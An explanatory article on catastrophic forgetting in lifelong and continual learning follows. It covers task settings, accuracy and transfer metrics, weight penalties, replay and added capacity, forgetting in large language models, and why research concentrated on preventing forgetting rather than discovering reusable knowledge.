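# Catastrophic Forgetting and the Discovery of Reusable Knowledge in Lifelong Learning

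## What lifelong learning asks of a learner

Lifelong learning is the part of machine learning that deals with data that keep changing. A system learns one task after another, and it should use what it learned on earlier tasks to get better at later ones while still being able to do the earlier ones. Nearly all of this research uses neural networks, but training a network on a new task tends to ruin its performance on old tasks, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

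Researchers disagree about whether forgetting is the central problem in lifelong learning. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for language models by how they mitigate forgetting. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) instead describes the subject as "the discovery and effective utilization of reusable knowledge" and treats preventing forgetting as one part of it.

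There is less disagreement that most of the effort has gone into preventing forgetting. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* that existing methods "overwhelmingly target" forgetting, and that researchers have given far less attention to how past tasks could help with future ones. Andrew Lampinen goes further in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* He thinks the field worked on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and that today's language models are weakest at building new learning on old. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) take a more moderate view in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They call forgetting the root cause of the difficulty but deny that preventing it would be enough.

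### From a fixed data set to a stream

Most machine learning begins with a fixed data set. In supervised learning, the learner receives inputs paired with correct answers and has to predict the answers for new inputs. In reinforcement learning, it acts in an environment and has to find behaviour that earns more reward, so its actions affect which data it sees next. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

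The steps work well if the examples are i.i.d., meaning drawn independently from a single distribution that never changes. Any small batch of training examples is then a fair sample of what the learner will face later, so a step that lowers the loss on the batch tends to lower it across the whole distribution.

Mendez and Eaton use a service robot to show how this breaks down. A robot that has learned to recognise plates in one kitchen will keep recognising them there, but then it moves to a kitchen with different plates, and later it has to recognise cutlery as well. Conventional training would need a large new data set at each change, whereas a lifelong learner should manage with a little data by adapting what it learned from the first set of plates. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, explain that examples are i.i.d. within each task, but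 the whole stream does not fit any fixed distribution because a long run of examples from one task comes before the first example of the next.

"Lifelong" and "continual" learning mean the same thing here, and some authors also use "incremental". Most of the literature divides the data stream into distinct tasks for convenience. Real change is often gradual, but methods that don't need task boundaries are much less developed.

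### Three settings and one objective

How hard the problem is depends on what the learner knows when it is tested. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguished three settings in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), and their terms are still used. A standard toy problem illustrates all three. Researchers split MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, into five pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and train the learner on one pair at a time.

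In **task-incremental** learning, the learner always knows which task it is facing. If a digit comes from the first pair, the learner knows that and only has to choose between 0 and 1. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compares this to a person learning several musical instruments, who always knows which one they are playing.

In **domain-incremental** learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change, and the learner does not know which task an input belongs to. With the digits, the question might always be whether a digit is even or odd. A more natural example is learning to recognise the same kinds of object indoors and then outdoors.

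In **class-incremental** learning, the list of possible answers grows. After training on five pairs of digits, the learner must pick among all ten, so it has to tell a 1 from a 2 even though they never appeared together in training. Let $x$ be the input, $c$ the task and $y$ the answer within the task. The learner must map $(x, c)$ to $y$ in the task-incremental setting, $x$ to $y$ in the domain-incremental setting, and $x$ to $(c, y)$ in the class-incremental setting.

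The usual objective is the same in all three, namely the average loss over every task so far:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathcal{L}_k\big(f_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the number of tasks the learner has met, $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss on task $k$, and $f_t^{(k)}$ is the learner's solution to task $k$ after task $t$. The subscript $t$ is needed because later training may change the solution to an early task, for better or worse. The learner usually cannot compute this average because it no longer has all the old data, so most methods approximate it.

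The average gives the oldest task the same weight as the newest, which is not always desirable. Mendez and Eaton imagine a robot that works for years in a small apartment and then moves to a large house. Its knowledge of the apartment may help at first, but keeping every detail of that floor plan could become a burden. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that minimising the average over past tasks makes sense as preparation for the future if future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones.

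### Joint and independent training

Lifelong learning falls between two other ways of training. Joint training uses the data from all tasks seen so far, so it minimises the average loss directly. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe it as replay (mixing stored examples of old tasks into current training) with an unlimited store, and note that researchers often treat it as an upper bound on performance. Independent training fits a new model to each task using only that task's data. If the designer keeps all the models and knows which one to use, there is no forgetting, but also no transfer between tasks.

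A method can look good or bad depending on the baseline it is compared with. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes each. In the task-incremental setting, plain sequential training ended with an average accuracy of 61.4%. Separate networks for each task, with the same total number of parameters, reached 76.8%, and joint training reached 78.8%. The eight other methods tested all beat sequential training comfortably, but six of them did worse than the separate networks. A method can beat separate networks only if learning one task helps with another, and van de Ven and colleagues conclude that researchers have often used baselines that are too weak.

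Joint training beat separate networks by only two points, so this test left little room for transfer to improve results. One likely reason is that every method, including separate networks, started from the same image-processing layers, which the researchers had already trained on a similar data set and then frozen, so some reuse took place before the first task began. One replay method with extra network capacity scored slightly higher than joint training, at 79.1%, so joint training was not a strict upper limit. In the far harder class-incremental version of the test, sequential training scored 7.7% and joint training 49.8%.

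### Reading an accuracy table

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a learner forgot old tasks or failed to learn new ones. In an extreme case given by Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, a network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one that scores 100% and then 0%, though the first network forgot everything and the second learned nothing new. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore proposed testing the learner on every task after each stage of training and recording the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Here is an invented example with three tasks, where guessing would score 0.50 on each.

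| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Going down a column follows one task through time. Accuracy on task 1 starts at 0.90 and slides to 0.70 and then 0.60 as the learner moves on. The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

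$$\text{ACC} = \frac{0.60 + 0.80 + 0.92}{3} \approx 0.773$$

Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the learner finished training on them and the end of the stream. The last task has had no time to change, so the average covers only the first two:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{(0.60 - 0.90) + (0.80 - 0.88)}{2} = -0.19$$

A negative value means forgetting. A positive value means that later tasks improved the learner's performance on earlier ones, which happens but is hard to achieve with neural networks.

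With $T$ tasks, final accuracy equals the average of the diagonal (each task's score just after its own training) plus $\frac{T-1}{T}$ times backward transfer. The diagonal here averages 0.90, so final accuracy is $0.90 - \frac{2}{3}(0.19) \approx 0.773$. A method that prevented all forgetting and changed nothing else would raise this learner's final accuracy to 0.90. Any further gain would have to come from later tasks improving earlier ones, or from learning each task better initially.

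Forward transfer means learning later tasks better because of earlier ones. It may appear as a better score before any training on the new task, as faster learning, or as a higher final score, and researchers have measured it in several ways that do not always agree. In the table, accuracy on task 3 was already 0.60 before the learner had trained on that task, which hints at forward transfer. Determining whether the first two tasks contributed to the final accuracy of 0.92 requires a comparison with a fresh model trained on task 3 alone. If that model would also reach 0.92, they contributed nothing to the final score.

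### Three aims and where they conflict

Mendez and Eaton give a lifelong learner three aims. It should do well on new tasks by using knowledge from old ones, without knowing in advance what the new tasks will be. It should do well when old tasks return, as when the robot goes back to the first kitchen. Its memory use should also stay under control, because a learner that stored every model and data set could not cope with a very long stream of tasks. Computation should be limited too, because retraining on all the old data takes a lot of it, even though storing that data may be easy.

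Learning new tasks conflicts with retaining old ones because both use the same parameters. Changing these parameters freely overwrites old skills, while barely changing them preserves those skills but limits how much the network can learn. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

A network can learn individual tasks better yet perform worse at the end of a sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on twenty tasks in sequence, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, final accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was -0.08. With five passes, final accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to -0.40. These results imply that average accuracy on each task just after training rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81. Separate networks improved from 0.56 to 0.67 with the extra passes.

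Mendez and Eaton point out that remembering old tasks can also help with new ones, if it pushes the learner towards knowledge general enough to work for many tasks. How often that happens is an empirical question.

Retention also conflicts with bounded memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method keeps some examples from each task and avoids updates that would raise the loss on them. On a CIFAR-100 stream of twenty tasks, its final accuracy was 0.487 with room for 200 stored examples and 0.654 with room for 5,120. The common practice in industry goes further and periodically retrains the whole network from scratch on all the data, despite the expense.

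In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) asked whether learning $k$ tasks in sequence can take less memory than learning each one separately. Their learner passes over the tasks once, may use any number of examples from each, and must end with one function that errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples from every task. They proved that, for some families of problems, any such learner needs memory proportional to $kdb/\epsilon$, where $b$ is the number of bits in one example and $d$ measures how rich the family of possible functions is. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks, much as if the learner kept a separate model for each.

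In the simplest version of the proof, roughly, each early task consists of a few random items, all labeled "yes". The final task then presents many "no" items that resemble the items of one earlier task. To separate the two kinds, the learner must have remembered that task's "yes" items, and because it could not have predicted which task this would be, it must have remembered those of every task. It could instead remember all the "no" items, but that would take as much memory. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng also showed that if a learner may go through the stream repeatedly, the memory it needs is close to what a single task requires after a number of passes that grows only logarithmically with $k/\epsilon$.

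Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) proved in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* that learning without forgetting is in general NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general algorithm. Each task has a set of parameter values that perform it well enough, and a learner that never forgets has to stay inside the overlap of all the sets so far. Doing so also requires what they call perfect memory of the past.

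These are worst-case results, and neither assumes that one task helps with another. In the simplest version of the memory proof, each task's items are random and unrelated to those of other tasks, so there is nothing to reuse. The dispute over the central problem is largely about how closely real streams resemble that construction. If they resemble it closely, the memory needed to avoid forgetting grows with every task, and research should aim to forget as little as possible with a given amount of memory. If real tasks have parts in common, as plates in two kitchens do, a learner can store the common part once and use it many times, and finding that part serves all three aims.

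## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is prevented

Each training step changes a network's parameters, or weights, in the direction that most steeply lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. If the batch contains only examples of a new task, the loss on older tasks does not affect that direction. Because the tasks share weights, a step that improves the new task also changes the network's answers on the old ones. In joint training, errors on the old tasks would push the weights back, but when tasks arrive in sequence, the old examples are no longer in the training data and the damage builds up.

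### The addition experiments

Psychologists drew attention to the effect while using neural networks to model human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving a 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it on the 17 matching sums involving a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, to 1% by round 10, and to zero by round 15.

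Neural networks forget more abruptly than people do. In a classic experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network in a similar way, it lost the first list abruptly. Changing the number of units, the size of the training steps or the amount of practice did not solve the problem, though the network learned both lists easily when trained on them together.

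Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks also failed to get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, and sometimes got worse.

Later work showed that a score of zero can exaggerate forgetting. French describes experiments in which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, so it must have kept much of the old learning, although other researchers found cases where it had not. Architecture also matters. In 2021, *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* reran the ones and twos problem with a different network design, and the loss on the ones kept falling during training on the twos.

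### Two tasks and two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Its prediction is $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, with input $(1,1)$ and target 2. Task B has one example, with input $(1,0)$ and target 0.

Training starts from weights $(0,0)$. On task A both inputs are 1, so each step raises both weights equally, and training stops at $(1,1)$, where the prediction is 2. On task B only $x_1$ is active. The model predicts 1 instead of 0, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now solves task B, but its prediction for task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

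The weights $(0,2)$ solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. Training did not find them because task B's example produces no gradient for $w_2$.

One training step on task B with step size $\eta$ changes the prediction for task A by

$$\Delta \hat{y}_A = -\eta\,(\hat{y}_B - y_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

where $y_B$ is task B's target and $x_A \cdot x_B$ is the overlap between the two inputs, here $1\cdot1 + 1\cdot0 = 1$. If the overlap were zero, training on B could not disturb A. In a deep network the same formula holds approximately for small steps, with the gradients of the outputs in place of the inputs.

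Overlap can also help. If task B's target had been 1, the weights learned on task A would have solved task B before any training on it. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* describes both effects in larger networks. When two tasks are similar, networks tend to adapt the representations they already have, which speeds up learning but worsens performance on the old task. When the tasks differ, networks tend to form new representations, so learning is slower and interference is weaker.

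Most early remedies tried to reduce the overlap. French's own method, activation sharpening, boosts the few most active units for each input and damps the others, so that different inputs use different units. It reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But French notes that networks with such sparse coding generalised less well to new examples.

Returning to old tasks also reduces forgetting. If the two-weight model alternates between A and B, its error on A after each round of training on B is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the weights approach $(0,2)$. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports a similar pattern in a network that cycled through ten image tasks. It forgot less in each cycle, until it almost stopped forgetting the first task. But a lifelong learner may never see a task again, so most methods protect old solutions in some other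 way.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation. Many settings of a large network's weights perform a task equally well, so there is probably a good solution to the new task close to the old one. The method looks for it by tying each weight to its old value with a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. The loss becomes

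$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ estimates how sharply task A's loss would rise if that weight moved. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of weights.

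The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The data from task A give a probability distribution over the weights, which becomes the starting distribution for task B. The true distribution is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a bell curve centred on the weights learned for A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, giving each task its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. A network trained without protection forgot the earlier scramblings. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When the penalty depended on each weight's importance, one network learned a long series of scramblings with only a modest rise in error. The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level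 play. Without the penalty, the total score never reached 1 out of 10, whereas agents with the penalty learned to play several games. Those agents also had a short-term store of experience for each game and a few weights specific to it, so the full system combined all three approaches to preventing forgetting.

The two-weight model shows where the method can fail. The Fisher matrix for task A is

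$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its diagonal treats the two weights as separately important. With $\lambda = 1$, the learner minimises $\frac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \frac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(w_2-1)^2$. The minimum is at $(0.5, 1)$, where the prediction is 1.5 for task A and 0.5 for task B, so the model solves neither. Tuning $\lambda$ does not help. The error is $1/(1+\lambda)$ on A and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on B, so the two always add up to 1.

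Task A requires only that the weights add up to 2, and the off-diagonal entries hold that information. With the full matrix, the penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, which equals task A's loss when $\lambda = 1$, and the learner finds $(0,2)$ for any positive $\lambda$.

The full matrix is impractical for real networks because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. In an example from *FIC-TSC* (2025), a network with 600,000 weights would need a matrix with 360 billion entries. Using only the diagonal requires just one importance value and one old value per weight, but it discards all the other entries. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.09 between the diagonal and the full matrix, on a scale where 1 means that they have the same shape. The version that used the full matrix also forgot less. In the two-weight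 example, the diagonal fails even though the overlap is 0.71.

Mendez and Eaton describe one compromise, which approximates the matrix in blocks and improves results with little extra overhead. The matrix in the example is also of a special kind that can be described completely by a single list of numbers, here $(1,1)$. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the fact that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have a Fisher matrix close to this kind.

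Another option is to penalise changes in the network's outputs on old inputs and let the weights move freely. In the example, moving the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$ preserves the answer to task A, while the shorter move to $(0,1)$ does not, so the distance between weights is a poor measure of forgetting. Output penalties need inputs on which to compare the old and new answers, so they often rely on stored data.

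### Replaying old examples

Replay adds the loss on a memory $M$ of old examples to that of the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$. In the two-weight model, storing task A's only example gives the loss $\frac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. This is the same function that the full Fisher matrix gave, so training again reaches $(0,2)$, at the cost of storing two inputs and a target.

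Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* that this approach can work. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had dismissed it because they expected a network trained repeatedly on a few stored examples to memorise them and do badly on everything else. Chaudhry and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into tasks of five classes and trained on 17 of them in sequence, in the task-incremental setting and with one pass over the data. The memory held one image per class, 85 in all. In the results below, forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy.

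| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 40.6 | 0.27 | 87 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 41.2 | 0.27 | 159 |
| A-GEM (blocks updates that raise the loss on stored examples) | 54.9 | 0.14 | 230 |
| Replay | 56.2 | 0.13 | 116 |
| Joint training | 68.3 | not measured | not measured |

With 13 images per class, the best version of replay reached 68.5%, matching joint training. Elastic weight consolidation did better on scrambled digits, where it raised accuracy from 53.5% to 63.1%, but replay with one example per class reached 70.2%.

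Chaudhry and colleagues then investigated why so few examples were enough. They trained a network on digits at one angle, stored ten of them, and moved on to digits at another angle. Training on the ten stored digits alone cut accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40%, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had feared. Training on the ten together with the new digits gave better accuracy on the first task than training on the new digits alone, however different the angles were. The network memorised the stored digits, but the new data usually kept it from learning a solution that worked only for them. When the tasks contradicted each other, as when an upside-down 2 looks like a 5, adding the new data instead lowered accuracy on the first task from 40% to 30%.

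Another advantage of replay is that stored examples can be used to measure the old loss directly at any weights, whereas a weight penalty relies on an estimate that is accurate only near the old solution. Mendez and Eaton suggest that Knoblauch and colleagues' proof that optimal continual learning requires perfect memory of the past may also help explain why replay beats penalties. But the proof concerns perfect retention, so it cannot explain why replay works so well with only one stored image per class.

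The main drawback is the memory needed to store examples. If its size is fixed, each task's share shrinks as more tasks arrive, so the choice of examples matters more. With about one image per class, random selection sometimes dropped whole classes, and accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with a method that kept the classes balanced. Some learners may not be able to store data at all, for instance because it is private.

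A model that can generate data can produce its own examples of earlier tasks to train on. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples prevented forgetting entirely, whereas plain training wiped out the earlier skills.

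Marek and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. When they instead replayed another model's pretraining text as ordinary training data, Llama forgot more than it did without replay. This may be because the text was new to Llama, so replaying it amounted to teaching another task.

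### Freezing and adding capacity

A learner can also freeze the weights that old tasks use. In the two-weight example, it could freeze both weights at 1 after task A and add a third weight, attached to $x_1$ and active only in task B. Training moves the new weight to -1, which cancels the frozen model's prediction of 1, so the model solves both tasks exactly. This method prevents all forgetting, but it requires knowing which task is current, and the model grows with every task.

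Practical methods try to limit how much the network grows. Mendez and Eaton describe dynamically expandable networks, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2018. The learner first retrains the old weights that seem relevant to the new task, and it adds units only if the loss stays above a threshold. If an old unit changes too much, the learner duplicates it. Hard attention to the task, by Serrà and colleagues, keeps the network's size fixed and learns a mask that selects which units each task uses. It also limits changes to units that earlier tasks need. Any network of fixed size eventually runs out of free units. Large pretrained models seem to have room for many tasks, and some methods teach them each new task by adding only a small module or a learned input.

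### What later tasks gain

All of these methods were designed to protect old tasks. They help later tasks only incidentally, if at all, because a new task starts from the shared weights learned on earlier ones. Mendez and Eaton conclude that such methods "make no substantial effort toward the discovery of reusable knowledge". The designer decides in advance which weights the tasks share, and that choice may not suit tasks whose relationships are unknown.

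Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined how much tasks share weights in a network trained with a weight penalty. When two digit tasks differed by only a few scrambled pixels, they depended on much the same weights throughout the network. When the scrambling was heavy, the tasks used different weights in the early layers and shared those near the output, since the labels were the same. So the network shared weights where the tasks had something in common, but the penalty did not reward it for finding more in common.

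Replay could in principle improve old tasks, since the learner keeps training on them alongside new ones, but according to Mendez and Eaton, most supervised experiments have not shown this. Chaudhry and colleagues did see old tasks improve when the digits in two tasks differed by less than 20 degrees of rotation, but the improvement appeared even without replay and came from the similarity of the tasks. Methods that add capacity usually reserve the new weights for later tasks, so old tasks cannot benefit from them. Modular methods try to avoid this by letting several tasks use and improve the same parts.

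### How much large models forget

Evidence that pretraining reduces forgetting goes back to the early 1990s. French describes how McRae and Hetherington pretrained networks on random samples from domains with highly regular structure, and catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning. New items from such a domain resemble those the network already handles, so learning them takes only small changes.

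Researchers later studied the question in much larger networks, and *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises their findings. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as they get bigger, possibly because bigger models represent different inputs with less overlap. Mehta and colleagues traced the benefit of pretraining to flatter regions of the loss, where changing the weights increases the loss less. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that Ramasesh and colleagues saw no benefit from size in networks without pretraining, and that in another early study longer training removed the advantage of size.

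Measurements on language models have not settled how model size affects forgetting. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), language models of every size tested lost substantial general ability when supervised training taught them to answer science questions accurately. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources. The losses also vary widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies whose results include drops of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

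Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much new training a model gets relative to its size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size, as the rise in loss on old text. The rise was 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million weights and 0.10 nats in one with 12 billion. This means that the probability of the correct next word fell, on a geometric average, by a factor of about 22 in the small model and by about 10% in the large one. But the large models had seen far fewer new words per weight, and they began to forget too when they were trained for longer.

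To study how forgetting depends on how full a model already is, Marek and colleagues pretrained small models of the same kind on different amounts of text and then taught them Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight had no room left, and it lost some English with each gain in Spanish, even with a penalty on changed predictions. When they compared models that had learned their pretraining data equally well, the larger ones forgot less. Replay made a much bigger difference than size. The two-weight model forgot even though it had spare capacity, and replay eliminated its forgetting, but replay cannot fully protect a network that is already full.

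How a model is pretrained also affects how much it later forgets. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. The resulting models were no better on their pretraining data than conventionally pretrained ones, and sometimes slightly worse, but they forgot less when they later learned to write code. The advantage held for models with 20 million to 150 million weights.

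Larger models may forget less even without pretraining, at least in robotics. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared four robot-control models trained from scratch. The smallest forgot the most, and the largest improved slightly on old tasks.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image classifiers of different widths on one dataset and then on another. In small networks, many of the units most active on the first dataset were also among the most active on the second, and these networks learned the second dataset less well. Wide networks mostly used different units. A large network may therefore forget less because it keeps tasks apart, which would not require reusing anything. However, the first dataset had random labels, so the networks had learned little worth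 reusing.

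## Why research concentrated on forgetting

The psychologists who documented catastrophic forgetting around 1990 wanted to model human memory. Research on lifelong learning began a few years later among people working on robots and reinforcement learning, who wanted to know whether a learner gets better at learning with experience.

### Learning the nth task

*Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (Ring, 1994) defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". The learner would build new skills from old ones. Ring's agent, CHILD, had a neural network that grew as it learned, and it extended skills by the same process that had built them. After solving one reinforcement-learning task, CHILD learned similar but harder tasks even faster. In *CHILD*, Ring (1997) presented this result as a first step towards continual learning.

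Thrun and Mitchell (1995) studied transfer in *Lifelong Robot Learning* because robots collect training data through real-world trials, which are slow. Most researchers at the time studied each robot task in isolation, but a robot that faces many tasks could learn what stays the same across them and then need fewer trials for each new one. Thrun and Mitchell tried two methods of this kind on a mobile robot that had to navigate unfamiliar indoor spaces and fetch an object.

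In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1996), Thrun tested the idea on photographs. The learner had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Some methods could also use 100 images of each of five other objects, such as a hat and a hammer. Those images could not serve as extra examples, since none of them showed a shoe or sunglasses. One method used them to train a network to predict whether two images show the same object. That task applies to any object, so the network could learn from the hat and the hammer that an object stays the same when its angle, size or lighting changes. To classify a new image, the method compared it with the image of the shoe.

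| Method | Uses the other five objects | Accuracy with one image of each (%) | Accuracy with 20 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | No | 60.4 | 81.0 |
| Shepard's method (average of all examples, weighted by closeness) | No | 60.4 | 70.5 |
| Shepard's method on a learned representation | Yes | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Same-or-different network | Yes | 75.2 | 87.3 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 59.7 | 88.4 |
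| One neural network trained on all the objects | Yes | 62.1 | not available |
| Neural network guided by the same-or-different network | Yes | 74.8 | 90.8 |

With one image of each object, three of the four methods that used the other objects scored about 75%, compared with about 60% for methods that ignored them and 50% for guessing. The fourth, which trained one network on all the data, gained almost nothing. That result matters for later work because most methods against forgetting transfer knowledge only by sharing a network across tasks. The benefit also shrank as data increased, with the best neural network's lead over the ordinary one falling from 15 points with one image to 2.4 points with 20 examples.

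Forgetting could not arise in this experiment because the learner had access to all the images of the earlier objects. In *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Thrun (1998) again found that methods that transferred knowledge between tasks generalised better from little data than methods that learned one task alone. Mendez and Eaton credit this work with introducing the concept of lifelong learning, though Thrun and Mitchell were already using the term in 1995.

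Deep learning changed the main question in lifelong learning research. Chen and Liu (2018) added a chapter on continual learning in deep networks to *Lifelong Machine Learning, Second Edition*, when the area had been active for only two or three years. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) attributes part of the new interest in the area to a work on deep reinforcement learning for video games. This description fits elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalizes changes to important weights, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested on Atari games in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After that paper, researchers mostly asked how a network could keep its old skills.

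### How strong the evidence is

Mendez and Eaton's survey is the most detailed review of this work. They describe two literatures that developed separately. Research on lifelong learning had concentrated on forgetting and mostly overlooked how to obtain knowledge that future tasks can use. Research on compositional learning had found reusable parts, but usually with all the tasks available at once. They sorted methods along six axes to bring the two literatures together.

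| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Learning setting | One task, many tasks at once, or tasks in sequence |
| Information about how tasks are built or related | Explicit, implicit in the input, or none |
| Learning paradigm | Supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning |
| Type of composition | Functional, temporal (one skill after another) or none |
| How the parts combine | Adding them together, chaining them in a fixed order, or any arrangement |
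| Application | Vision, robotics, language, questions about images, audio or toy problems |

Most of the lifelong methods were supervised, non-compositional and tested on images. The survey's appendix lists about fifteen supervised lifelong methods with functional composition and more than sixty without any composition. These methods are not a random sample of the field, because Mendez and Eaton drew mainly on peer-reviewed papers from machine-learning conferences since 2017. Both have also developed compositional methods. None of the six axes covers a method's purpose, and a method can transfer knowledge without composing anything, as Thrun's same-or-different network did. The claim about forgetting therefore rests on how Mendez and Eaton group methods by mechanism. Four of their six groups (penalties, replay, generated replay and added capacity) consist of methods meant mainly to prevent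 forgetting, and one consists of methods that look for reusable knowledge.

Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, made a more systematic count. They took every paper from four conferences in 2022 and 2023 whose title contained "incremental", "continual", "forgetting", "lifelong" or "catastrophic", and removed the false matches. All but three of the remaining 77 papers limited how many old examples the learner could store, and most stored no raw examples. More than half never mentioned how much computation was needed. The count is direct evidence that memory limits dominated, but only indirect evidence of a focus on forgetting, since forgetting is hard to avoid when a learner can keep little old data.

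Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, complain that many researchers claim state-of-the-art results in continual learning after testing only on sequences of classification tasks. Theirs is a position paper and does not count how many do this. It shares four authors with Verwimp and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent sources.

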